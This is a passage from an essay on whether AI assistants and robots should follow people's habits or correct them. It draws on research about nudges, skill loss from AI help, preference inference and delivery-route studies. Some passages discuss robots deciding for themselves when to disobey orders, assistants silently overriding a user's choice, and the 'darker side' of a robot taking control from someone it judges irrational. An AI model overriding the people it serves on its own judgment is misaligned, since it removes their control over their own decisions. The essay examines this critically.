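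Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but that in the meantime designers should make them err towards obedience. That advice suits habits well, because a routine that looks wasteful may have a reason the helper has no record of. It is hard to say how much a helper can learn about such reasons by watching.

### Whether there is a true preference to serve

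Milli and colleagues assume that the person has definite preferences and sometimes gives the wrong order. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that such preferences always exist. They criticize the practice of removing apparent errors from people's choices and treating what is left as what they really want. They argue that this practice assumes a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions, and that psychology gives us no reason to believe in that agent.

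In one experiment, some students received a coffee mug and said what they would sell it for, while others chose between a mug and various sums of money. The median value was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. Owning a mug for a few minutes doesn't seem like a good reason to value it more than twice as highly, but the experiment doesn't show which figure is the mistake.

Infante and colleagues then imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has the same tastes but perfect information, intelligence and self-control. Even though SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, there may be no correct way to weigh health against enjoyment. In that case, he makes no error by taking whichever is displayed more prominently, and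 Joe has no true preference for a cafeteria manager to follow.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can sometimes tell what a person really prefers. If Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, he would really rather have the fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *On the Econ within*, answer that Joe's regrets also depend on where he is. He regrets the cake when he sees his waistline in the mirror, but when he is hungry in the cafeteria, he might equally regret having brought too little money to buy it. Anyone who takes the regret at the mirror as Joe's real preference has to assume that this is when he reasons correctly, which brings back the inner rational agent.

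Hausman later accepted that this criticism holds against Thaler and Sunstein. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (Hausman, 2022) justifies nudges by rules of thumb about what is good for people. For example, fruit is healthier than chocolate mousse, it is good to be healthier, and mousse has no other generally important benefit. People who love mousse may dispute the last claim, but Hausman claims only that such rules hold for most people. He thinks this is enough to justify putting the fruit at the front, but not enough to justify coercion. This defence of nudging is more candid, but it gives up Thaler and Sunstein's hope of relying only on people's own judgements.

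The criticism has much less force when two methods differ only in how much money or effort they take. Some energy companies sell exactly the same product at different prices, and Infante and colleagues themselves see no problem in saying that a customer who pays more than necessary has made a mistake. Setting six column widths with two commands is a lot like switching to the cheaper tariff, because the widths come out the same. The slow method has the small attraction of showing progress at every step, but few people would knowingly use twice the keystrokes for that.

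Someone who likes to steer an assistive robot by hand is more like Joe. They may value both speed and control, and weigh them differently when they are tired or in a hurry. A helper that corrected them to serve their "true preference" might be deciding for them how much each one matters.

### Giving reasons, changing defaults and taking over

A helper can correct a habit by giving reasons, by nudging or by overriding the person, and the objections are stronger against some of these than others. Infante and colleagues quote an earlier paper by Hausman and Welch, which argued that rational persuasion respects both a person's liberty and their control over their own decisions. Nudges that exploit flaws in people's decision-making leave the options open but weaken that control. Sunstein blurs the difference between persuasion and these nudges by using "nudge" broadly enough to include reminders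 and warnings. A message saying that two commands would do the job gives the person a reason to consider, while a menu preset to change every column works even if they don't think about it.

Giving reasons also works best when the assistant doesn't know everything the person cares about. If a commuter orders a ticket for the slow train and the assistant says the fast one would save 40 minutes, the commuter can answer that a friend is on the slow train. If the assistant selects the fast train by default, the commuter can still change it, provided they notice. If it overrides the order without telling them, they won't find out until they reach the platform.

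A helper that gives reasons doesn't need a theory of anyone's true preferences, because the person weighs the reasons. But how it presents them can still steer the person's decision. Sunstein describes a patient, Thomas, who agrees to an operation when his doctor stresses what he could lose without it, but would have refused if the doctor had stressed what he could lose by having it. An assistant could similarly tell somebody who does a task 30 times a day that a new method saves 4 seconds each time, or that it saves more than seven hours a year, and both would be true. It would be fairer to give both figures, along with the time needed to learn the new method.

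The objection that correction is insulting applies most strongly to overrides and hidden nudges, and much less to corrections that the person asked for. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise an AI system to bring their current behaviour into line with their longer-term goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals. The commuter might tell the assistant to book the fast train even if they order a different one, unless they confirm that order. The assistant would then be overriding the order under the commuter's own rule, which they could cancel at any time.

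Conly would reply that giving people reasons often doesn't work. Experiments would have to show how often it changes their habits, but if she is right, a helper that only explains will leave many people as they were. That matters little when the habit wastes 4 seconds, but the case for stepping in to stop someone is much stronger when they keep taking two medicines that are dangerous together.

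## The case for building the person's own ability

An assistant can set six column widths correctly with the person's method or a better one, but people who hold the third view would also ask what the person can do without the assistant. They think a good helper accepts slower or rougher results now so that the person can do more unaided later. For example, a driving instructor lets the pupil drive, even though the trip takes longer, so that the pupil learns.

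Unaided ability matters partly because help isn't always available and because somebody has to check it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) argue in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* that people need to understand code to catch the errors in what AI writes, and that junior programmers who rely heavily on AI may not learn enough to do so. Some skills also matter because others depend on them. A calculator can handle fractions, but Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* that someone who never masters fractions can't learn algebra. And some people want to be good at something for its own sake, like the programmer in Yang's reports who had told an assistant not to write complete code.

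None of this gives much reason to teach people a faster way to set column widths. In the earlier example, the faster method took 20 minutes to learn and saved 4 seconds per use. If an assistant normally sets widths for somebody 30 times a day but is unavailable on one working day in 100, that person would do the task themselves about 75 times in a year of 250 working days. The faster method would save them five minutes a year, so it would take four years to make up for the time spent learning it. The stakes are much higher for a doctor who sometimes has to examine patients without AI, because a lapse in skill can mean a missed growth.

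### Boosts and nudges

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) use the word "boost" for an intervention that makes people more competent to choose for themselves. Unlike a nudge, which works with the abilities people already have, a boost improves those abilities and lets people decide what to do with them.

Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 80% of cases but gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy people. Most people would struggle to say how worrying a positive result is. It's easier with counts. Out of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and 8 of them test positive, but so do about 95 of the 990 healthy people. Only 8 of the 103 people who test positive are ill, or about 8%. A leaflet that gives these counts is a short-term boost, because it helps only with that one test. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff also describe a computer tutorial that taught people to turn probabilities into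 counts themselves. It was a long-term boost, because people who took it did just as well 15 weeks later.

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff compare nudges and boosts for retirement saving. In a nudge called Save More Tomorrow, employees agree now to pay more into their pensions whenever their salary rises. It works because people mind giving up future money less than present money, and because they rarely get round to leaving a scheme. A boost might instead teach simple rules about money. In one study, small-business owners learned to keep business and household cash in two separate drawers and to leave an IOU when they moved money between them. This training improved their financial practices more than a standard accounting course did. But nobody had tested a boost of this kind for pensions, and Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff don't claim that it would raise savings more than the nudge.

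They suggest telling the two apart by removing the intervention and seeing what people do. It was probably a nudge if people go back to their old behaviour, and more likely a boost if the new behaviour lasts. The effect of a width menu preset to change every column would probably end as soon as its user opened a different program, but someone who had learned the two-command method could still use it there. The distinction isn't sharp, because people who follow a nudge every day may form a routine that outlasts it.

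A boost needs the person's cooperation, so it is harder to impose than a default and seems less open to Shiffrin's complaint about insult. But it can still be imposed, as when an assistant withholds an answer from someone who never asked for a lesson. The assistant's designers have then replaced that person's judgement about how to spend the afternoon with their own.

### An adviser that reasons with the user

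People often want an ability but keep acting in ways that prevent them from gaining it. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) proposes a personal AI adviser for such cases. The adviser would have one model of how its user lives now and another of the person they would like to become, and would give advice to help narrow the gap.

In Lang's main example, a lapsed vegetarian asks whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered. The adviser mentions the user's wish to be a vegetarian, and the user replies that being a vegetarian isn't who they are. The adviser may have misunderstood the user from the start, the user may really have changed, or the user may still hold the value and be making excuses for a lapse. An adviser that always holds people to their original aims will get in the way of those who have changed, while one that accepts every new statement will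 help people talk themselves out of things they still care about. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem.

Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user owe each other reasons. The adviser might ask what has changed, or whether the user has found an aim too demanding before and then managed it. It would expect a fuller explanation for a large, sudden change than for a small one. Users' feeling that they have let themselves down suggests a lapse, but if the old aim now feels like somebody else's, they have probably moved on. The adviser may decline to revise its model of the user until it hears a good reason, but it is not allowed to veto what the user does.

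That last limit makes the proposal compatible with the rule that a new instruction overrides a stored profile. Suppose a programmer who wanted to learn now asks for complete code every day. The adviser could write the code and ask whether they have given up on learning or just have a deadline. If they just have a deadline, their goal of learning still holds, and the adviser can return to it next week.

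Lang concedes that people may trust such an adviser too much. A user who hears that they "really" want to be more disciplined may believe it even if it is false, and then live up to it. Lang therefore suggests that the adviser stick to plain factual statements by default. Questions can also put people off, as they did in Yang's investment experiment. Lang's proposal is philosophical, and only an experiment could show whether co-reasoning helps people reach their aims or mostly wears them down. Co-reasoning seems best suited to the few habits a person has already said they want to change.

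### What people can do once the help is gone

Liu and colleagues ran three randomised trials with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, some participants worked through 12 fraction problems with an AI assistant that already had the solutions, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave them three more problems. The other participants did all 15 problems unaided. Participants could skip any problem, and because wrong answers carried no penalty, the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up. The second trial repeated the first with better controls, and the third used reading comprehension. Each session lasted about 15 minutes.

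| Trial | People analysed | Solved after AI help | Solved without AI throughout | Skipped after AI help | Skipped without AI throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. Solving three was easy with AI, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group. In the second trial, they screened people beforehand with an unaided test, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was small enough to be chance.

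How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. These groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated to begin with.

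Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after the help ended, so they don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of this research, notes that a drop measured that soon may partly reflect motivation or the change in conditions. The comparison group had also just practiced on a dozen problems, so much of the gap could be skill that the AI users failed to gain rather than skill they lost.

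*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school maths pupils in Turkey. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot, a second with an AI tutor, and a third without AI. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the tutor used input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports that the chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%, but that on the exam, which everyone took without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the group that had practised without it. The tutor group did about as well as the group without AI, so the hints prevented the loss, but the gains in practice didn't carry over to the exam.

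Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library that none of them had used, and gave half of them an AI assistant. On a 27-point quiz taken afterwards without AI, the assisted group scored 4.15 points lower. They also weren't significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone.

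Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the assisted programmers into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
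| Asked a little at first, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

These groups are tiny and self-selected. Still, the people in the first and fourth rows all let the assistant write the code, and the main difference was that those in the first row then worked to understand it. The slowest group also learned the least, so taking longer doesn't by itself lead to learning. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with AI agents that write code without anyone having to think up a question, and programmers now use such agents routinely.

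Other experiments fit this pattern. In a logic-puzzle experiment described in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), later skill depended more on how much of the reasoning people had done themselves than on how often they had asked for help. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, even found that AI improved learning. They gave 210 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about a topic such as gene editing and write an essay on it, and allowed half of them to use ChatGPT. The students with access scored 6.3 percentage points higher on an unaided test straight afterwards, and they were still ahead a week later. They used the AI mostly to explain difficult ideas, and only 16% had it draft text. However, they also broke the test rules more often, which could have inflated their scores.

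### Helping people to ask for less

If the damage comes from asking for whole answers, a helper might keep those answers available but make people more aware of how they use them. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tested this with 704 adults in Britain, who practised ten fraction problems and then did six unaided. Their assistant offered guidance by default and gave a full answer only to people who explicitly asked for it. Access to the assistant did no clear harm. People who had it solved 62% of the final problems and those without AI solved 65%, a difference that could easily be chance.

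Some participants also saw a short message after each problem that described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their own understanding. Their odds of asking for a full answer were about half those of people who didn't see the messages, and their odds of solving a final problem were about 1.5 times as high. The messages seem to have interrupted a habit of asking for full answers. Among people who didn't see them, 70% of requests for a full answer were followed by another on the next problem, compared with 56% among people who did.

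Maier and colleagues also tried giving people ten points for a correct answer reached alone or with guidance, and only one for a correct answer after seeing the full answer. The points made people use the assistant less overall, but didn't clearly reduce requests for full answers or improve final test scores. The messages are closer to a boost, since they gave people information about themselves and let them decide what to do. The evidence for the messages is thin, though. Maier and colleagues had predicted the direction of the effects and used one-sided tests. With two-sided tests, both results would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The final test also came straight after practice, so we don't yet know whether people would keep asking for less once the messages stopped.

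### Skills people already have

Learners in these studies mostly failed to gain a skill, but experienced people can also lose one they had. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a study of specialists in Poland who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. They began using an AI system that highlights adenomas, a type of precancerous growth, but they had it only on some days. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it in the three months after.

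Nobody randomly assigned the doctors or patients, so something else may have changed between the two periods. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the study contested and points out that an earlier randomised trial found no benefit from this kind of AI. The paper also makes a comparison with aviation, where automation has left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation and diagnose problems. Lenharo also reports on accountants whose software had done certain routine tasks for more than a decade. When they lost the software, they had forgotten how to do several of those tasks.

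Customer support agents, by contrast, seem to have learned from their AI helper. Tsipursky describes a study of 5,172 agents at one company who received AI-suggested replies during live chats. They resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and the newer and less skilled agents gained the most. When the system went down, agents who had used it kept some of the improvement, and the less experienced ones had begun to communicate more like the company's best agents. The outages were a natural, though uncontrolled, version of the removal test that Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff recommend.

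Tsipursky suggests that the agents learned because they could revise each suggestion, see how the customer reacted, and apply the lesson in the next chat. A pupil who copies out a solution does none of these things. This explanation is plausible, but no study has yet tested it directly. The agents also started with little skill to lose, unlike the highly skilled doctors.

Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, gives a reason to be careful about judging people's ability from their practice records. Two people can produce the same work with AI but learn very different amounts. Among competitive programmers who started in the AI era and reached a leading university contest, those whose practice had come to look more AI-assisted tended to do better when AI was banned. But having to qualify probably excluded people who had let AI do their practice for them.

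### How help can reduce effort

Engineers who build rehabilitation robots have a fairly precise explanation for why help can make people try less. After a stroke, a patient may practise lifting an arm in a motorised frame that supplies whatever force the patient can't. In 2008, Eric Wolbrecht, David Reinkensmeyer and colleagues reported that patients who could rely on such a robot put in less effort themselves, and called this slacking. The patients weren't necessarily choosing to do less, because the body seems to save effort automatically when a movement is already going well.

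The engineers' answer was assist-as-needed control, in which the robot's help fades when errors are small. A simple version of the rule is

next force = f × current force + g × error

Here the error is how far the last lift fell short, g is how strongly the robot responds to it, and f is the share of its current force that the robot keeps. The robot never withdraws help if f is 1, but if f is less than 1, the help fades unless errors keep renewing it.

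For example, suppose a lift takes 10 units of force, and a patient and a robot begin by supplying 5 each. From one lift to the next, the patient's force falls by 5% but rises by 30% of any shortfall. The robot adds 40% of the shortfall to its own force, so g is 0.4. One version of the robot otherwise keeps all its force (f = 1), and another keeps 60% (f = 0.6). On the next lift, the patient supplies 4.75 with either version. The first version still supplies 5, so the lift falls short by 0.25. The second supplies 3, so the lift falls short by 2.25, which raises the patient's force to 5.19 on the lift after that.

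| Lifts since the start | Patient's force, f = 1 | Shortfall, f = 1 | Patient's force, f = 0.6 | Shortfall, f = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.75 | 0.25 | 4.75 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 3.65 | 0.27 | 6.94 | 1.46 |
| 20 | 2.76 | 0.21 | 7.40 | 1.29 |
| 50 | 1.19 | 0.09 | 7.50 | 1.25 |

The first robot produces nearly perfect lifts while the patient does less and less. With the second, every lift falls about an eighth short, but the patient ends up supplying three quarters of the force. The third view accepts worse results now in exchange for more of the person's own effort. The robot's help has to fade quickly enough compared with the patient's effort, or the robot will still end up doing most of the work. Wolbrecht and colleagues found that adding the fading term did make stroke patients contribute more during training, but a patient who tries harder in the frame won't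 necessarily recover better outside it.

A chatbot that answers every question in full is like the robot with f = 1. One that faded its help might give a worked example first, then a hint, and later only check the person's answer, returning to fuller help if they got stuck. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone starts to feel harder. The comparison with the robot is loose because people choose to ask for an answer and can learn to choose differently. The messages in Maier and colleagues' experiment may have helped them do so.

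### Respecting a method without doing the work

These studies compared people who had help with people who didn't, or compared different kinds of help, and the losses appeared mainly where people had left the thinking to the AI. None of them compared a helper that followed people's own methods with one that changed them, so they don't show that a helper makes people less able by going along with their habits. A person can do all or none of the work whether the helper follows their method or corrects it.

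| What the helper does | The habit | What the person practises |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the remaining columns one at a time | Stays | Nothing |
| Overrides the person and uses the two commands | Stays, but the helper bypasses it | Nothing |
| Makes the width menu open faster | Stays | The old method |
| Presets the menu to change every column | Changes in this program | A shortcut that may not exist elsewhere |
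| Explains the two commands and leaves the person to it | May change | Whichever method they choose |
| Coaches the person through the two commands | Probably changes | The new method |

The first two rows differ in whether the assistant respects the person's way of working, but they have the same effect on practice. Concern about skill loss therefore counts against an assistant that overrides the person's method as much as against one that takes over the work and does it the old way. It may count more against overriding, because someone who watches the assistant use their own method at least sees familiar steps.

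The adaptive keyboard is a harder case. Findlater and Wobbrock's participants still typed every word themselves, so they kept practising their spelling and finger movements. But the keyboard took over part of the aiming, much as the first robot fills in the missing force, so a badly aimed touch didn't always produce a wrong letter. After a year, the typist might therefore be less accurate on somebody else's tablet, though Findlater and Wobbrock didn't test this. For someone whose hands shake, being able to type would matter much more than that loss of accuracy.

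Accommodation can still leave people less able than they might have been. The architect who clears ceiling lines one at a time doesn't get worse at it when an assistant makes each cut faster, but he gets no practice with the better command. How much that matters depends on whether he wants the skill and how often he will need it alone. Correction can also fail to build ability. A daily reminder, for example, may keep someone taking their pills without building a routine that would continue if their phone broke.

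This gives a helper more options than the three views suggest. It can take over the parts of a task that the person doesn't want to be good at, leave them the parts they want to keep, and follow the person's way of working on both. The helper has to know which parts are which, but the person may not have thought about it until the helper is switched off. A robot helping an older person at home faces the same choice whenever it could either make the tea or stand by while they make it.

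## How to tell a mistake from a preference or hidden knowledge

Suppose somebody drives to work along the coast every day, although the motorway would be 15 minutes faster. They may never have compared the two routes, or they may like the view. They may also know that the motorway exit backs up on weekday mornings, which their navigation app doesn't take into account. A helper should respond differently in each case. People who want helpers to work around odd habits expect most of those habits to have good reasons, while people who favour correction expect more of them to be mistakes. They therefore disagree partly about facts, which are hard to establish by watching.

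### What watching can't show

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from how well they pursue it. If a driver takes the coast road, for example, they may like that route or may be trying and failing to take the fastest one, and their choice fits both explanations equally well.

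| What the driver wants | How the driver plans | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Badly | Takes the coast road |
| The view | Well | Takes the coast road |

In their model, a person has a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. If π is the person's behaviour, then

p(R) = π

The helper sees a person's behaviour (π) and has to work out both what the person wants (the reward function, R) and how they turn what they want into actions (the planner, p). This is like learning that two numbers add up to 10 and having to name the first one. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the person wants. Watching for longer doesn't help, since this is true even if the helper already knows what the person would do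 in every possible situation.

Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by choosing the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and they find that some of the simplest ones are absurd. Applied to the driver, three of these would be:

- The driver wants nothing at all and just takes the coast road.
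- The driver wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly.
- The driver wants the opposite of everything they do, and gets every choice wrong.

Each of these needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A believable account needs more detail, such as how much the driver underestimates the time the coast road takes, and on which days. Choosing the simplest account can't even distinguish a set of wants from its exact opposite, because reversing both the wants and the planner gives the same behaviour and takes almost no extra code. The result depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue but don't prove that believable accounts are more complex.

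A helper that always accommodates in effect assumes the second explanation on the list, while one that always corrects assumes that everybody wants speed. Watching the driver for longer can't show that either assumption is wrong, because both can explain anything the driver does. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs "normative assumptions" and point out that people must share many of them, since we often agree about when somebody else is being irrational.

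So the theorem means that a helper has to bring some assumptions of its own, not that the problem is hopeless. It is fairly safe to assume that nobody wants extra keystrokes when setting column widths, but there is no equally safe assumption about the coast road. A wrong assumption can also do real damage, because a robot that has decided somebody is irrational has a reason to take control away from them. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the "darker side" of the argument that a robot may serve people better by disobeying them.

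### Assuming a known bias

It helps to assume that people make particular kinds of mistake. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a program that includes false beliefs and temptation among the possible explanations for a choice. In one example, Alice sets off towards a vegetarian café by the shortest path, passes a donut shop on the way, and goes in.

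They model temptation as hyperbolic discounting, in which rewards lose value steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that. Suppose a reward t minutes away feels worth 1/(1 + t) of its full value, and Alice values the café meal at 15 points and a donut at 10. When she sets out, the donut shop is 8 minutes away and the café is 10, so the donut feels worth about 1.1 points (10/9) and the meal about 1.4 (15/11), and she heads for the café. When she reaches the door of the donut shop, the donut feels worth its full 10 points, while the meal, still 2 minutes away, feels worth only 5.

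Evans and colleagues then gave their program three trips, on which the same person chose donuts twice and the café once. It estimated a 0.59 probability that the person prefers the café. A program that didn't allow for temptation inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café trip as noise. The researchers also asked 120 people, who knew that Alice had favoured the café before, to explain walks like hers. They rated temptation the highest of the explanations.

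A probability of 0.59 is not much better than a coin toss, so it doesn't justify keeping someone out of a donut shop. But it is a good reason not to treat the number of visits as a measure of preference. The same applies to the paper's example of someone who smokes every day but wishes they didn't.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness and excessive optimism, and tested how well a program could infer what each person wanted. When the program treated a consistent bias as random error, it could do worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial guess. It did better when it knew the type of bias, even if it was wrong about its strength.

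They also found that a bias can reveal what someone wants. In their driving example, drivers who plan far ahead behave the same way whether or not they care about speed. Short-sighted drivers start to overtake if they care about speed and stay in lane if they don't, so a program that accounts for the short-sightedness can tell which drivers care. The researchers used simulations because checking the program's answers about real people would have required knowing what each person truly wanted, which was the problem they were trying to solve.

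Fu and Gray's account of slow methods can supply such an assumption for everyday habits. If people tend to take whichever step is easy and shows a result at once, a typist will centre titles with the space bar whether or not they would prefer the centring command. Even a thousand titles centred that way would be very weak evidence of what the typist prefers.

### Asking people, and watching more of what they do

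A person can tell a helper things that no record contains, like the friend on the slow train. But people aren't always reliable about themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed people's answers about their own values, and some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other. People also tend to overlook their own biases. A concrete question, such as "Is there a reason you leave this street until last?", is probably safer than asking how much they value efficiency, because the answer is easier to check.

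Another approach is to look for motives across many activities. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) describes a system that takes screenshots of a person's computer for several days and has an AI model write down what the person did. First for each day and then across days, the model groups observations that recur or seem to be in tension and suggests a motive for each group. One observation can support several motives. For example, juggling administrative tasks looks like overcommitment in someone who has also volunteered for extra duties, but like procrastination in someone with a lot of urgent work unfinished.

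Nine people rated statements about themselves from this system and from an earlier one that mostly recorded facts. On a scale from −3 to 3, this system's statements scored 1.17 for revealing something important about who the person was, and the earlier system's scored −0.37. This system's statements scored slightly lower for accuracy, 1.30 against 1.72, but that difference could be due to chance. Another 12 people rated actions that an AI agent offered to take for them. Actions based on inferred motives scored 4.60 out of 7 for addressing the person's underlying needs, and actions based only on the task scored 3.84. Both kinds seemed equally useful in the moment.

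The people in these trials judged the accuracy themselves, and most people are fairly easily persuaded by a thoughtful-sounding description of their own character. The system also made some clear mistakes. It noticed that one man's cooking with friends competed with his research, and presented this as a problem. He agreed that the two competed but not that anything was wrong, and asked, "Is my life in disarray because I cook too much?" The screenshots could show where his time went, but not whether research should come first. The system treated research as the priority, which was wrong in his case. Another participant found that several statements didn't fit her, because the system had only watched her during spring break.

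### Packers who switch boxes

Workplaces provide better evidence, because researchers can measure what happens when people depart from instructions. Sun, Zhang and colleagues studied warehouses run by Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (2022). An algorithm assigned items to boxes and set the packing order to minimize wasted space. Packers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages, and those packages took longer to pack.

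Sun and colleagues identify two causes of packers' deviations from an algorithm's instructions. In information deviations, the packer knows more than the algorithm and finds a better solution. In complexity deviations, the packer can't carry out the instruction precisely, or doesn't want to. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025) explain in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery* that some of the algorithm's solutions are impossible in practice, while others would work but take more effort than the packer is willing to make.

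The longer packing times don't show that the packers were usually wrong to switch boxes. Suppose a normal package takes 60 seconds, and one with a box that turns out to be too small takes 80 because the packer has to fetch another. Packages with a switch then take a third longer, even though every switch was necessary. A fair test would compare switching with following the instruction for the same package, but packers sometimes can't follow the instruction.

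The researchers changed the algorithm rather than trying to change the packers' behavior. They used machine learning to predict which packages a packer was likely to move to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. They then randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. Among the targeted packages, the new algorithm reduced switches to larger boxes from 29.5% to 23.8% and cut average packing time by 4.5%. While the study was still under review, Miller (2020) reported in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* that the algorithm could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

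Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than most of what we have on habits. But the gains apply only to the targeted packages, and packers still switched boxes for nearly a quarter of those. I think the most useful lesson for other helpers is that the new algorithm could respond to a likely switch without first determining whether the packer was well informed or just wanted an easier job. That works when a helper can easily plan around the habit. A manager deciding whether to retrain the packers or measure the boxes again would still need to know why they switch.

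### Two views of delivery drivers

In 2021, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held a contest that treated experienced drivers as the experts. Amazon's software gave its drivers a planned order of stops, which they often changed. Merchán, Arora and colleagues (2022) describe the contest's aim in *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* as producing routes that reflect the "tacit knowledge of seasoned drivers". Contestants studied 6,112 past routes from five American metropolitan areas and tried to match the order of stops on 3,072 others. Amazon had graded the quality of the routes as high, medium or low, based on driver experience, customer satisfaction and productivity. It tested contestants only on routes with high grades.

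These routes weren't the fastest available. Cook, Held and Helsgaun, whose program won the contest, calculated the quickest route for 1,107 high-graded trips in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021). The drivers' routes took 12.9% longer on average, about 3 hours 24 minutes of travel instead of 3 hours 1 minute. Drivers tended to finish one small zone before starting the next, but this habit explains only about a quarter of the gap, because a computed route that did the same was only 3.5% longer than the quickest one.

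Amazon's explanation was that drivers know where they can park, when traffic is bad and which roads are hard to use. That is plausible, but the data can't confirm it. For instance, the extra time did little to improve punctuality. The drivers missed 647 delivery windows on these trips, while computed zone-by-zone routes that ignored the windows missed at most 695. Some of the pattern may have come from Amazon's planned routes, which the drivers were adjusting and which Cook and colleagues never saw. In *Learn Global and Optimize Local*, another entry, Ghosh, Kuiper and colleagues (2021) allow that the order of zones might reflect local information, ease of navigation or "merely a preference".

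Programs can learn these patterns without determining whether they reflect mistakes, preferences or hidden knowledge. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models of expert decision making* (2026) recovers readable rules from the same routes, and these rules predict new routes better than travel costs alone. But a rule can predict that a driver will finish one zone first without explaining why.

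The grades are also an imperfect standard. *Generating Practical Last-mile Delivery Routes using a Data-informed Insertion Heuristic* (Rashidi, Nourinejad and Roorda, 2024) found that high-graded routes had less backtracking and smoother turns, but also more packages per stop, which has little to do with the driver's choices. When the researchers designed routes to resemble the high-graded ones, the median travel time was 12.7% longer than on the drivers' own routes. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) objects that the contest left out a route's total cost, one of the main things delivery companies want to reduce.

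Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul studied 1.4 million deliveries in Shanghai and reached a much less flattering view of drivers. They calculated the quickest order of stops for 54,390 routes and compared it with the order the couriers followed. Couriers went to the calculated next stop only 47% of the time. They strongly favoured nearby stops, even when this made the whole route longer. The researchers estimated that the median route took 54% longer than the calculated one, and that only 6.2% of routes were as fast or faster.

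They also looked for signs that the couriers knew something the predictions missed. If couriers were avoiding traffic, their longer routes should have gone faster than predicted, but the researchers found no such relationship. In case couriers were trying to save distance instead of time, the researchers repeated the analysis with the shortest route as the standard, and again found a preference for nearby stops.

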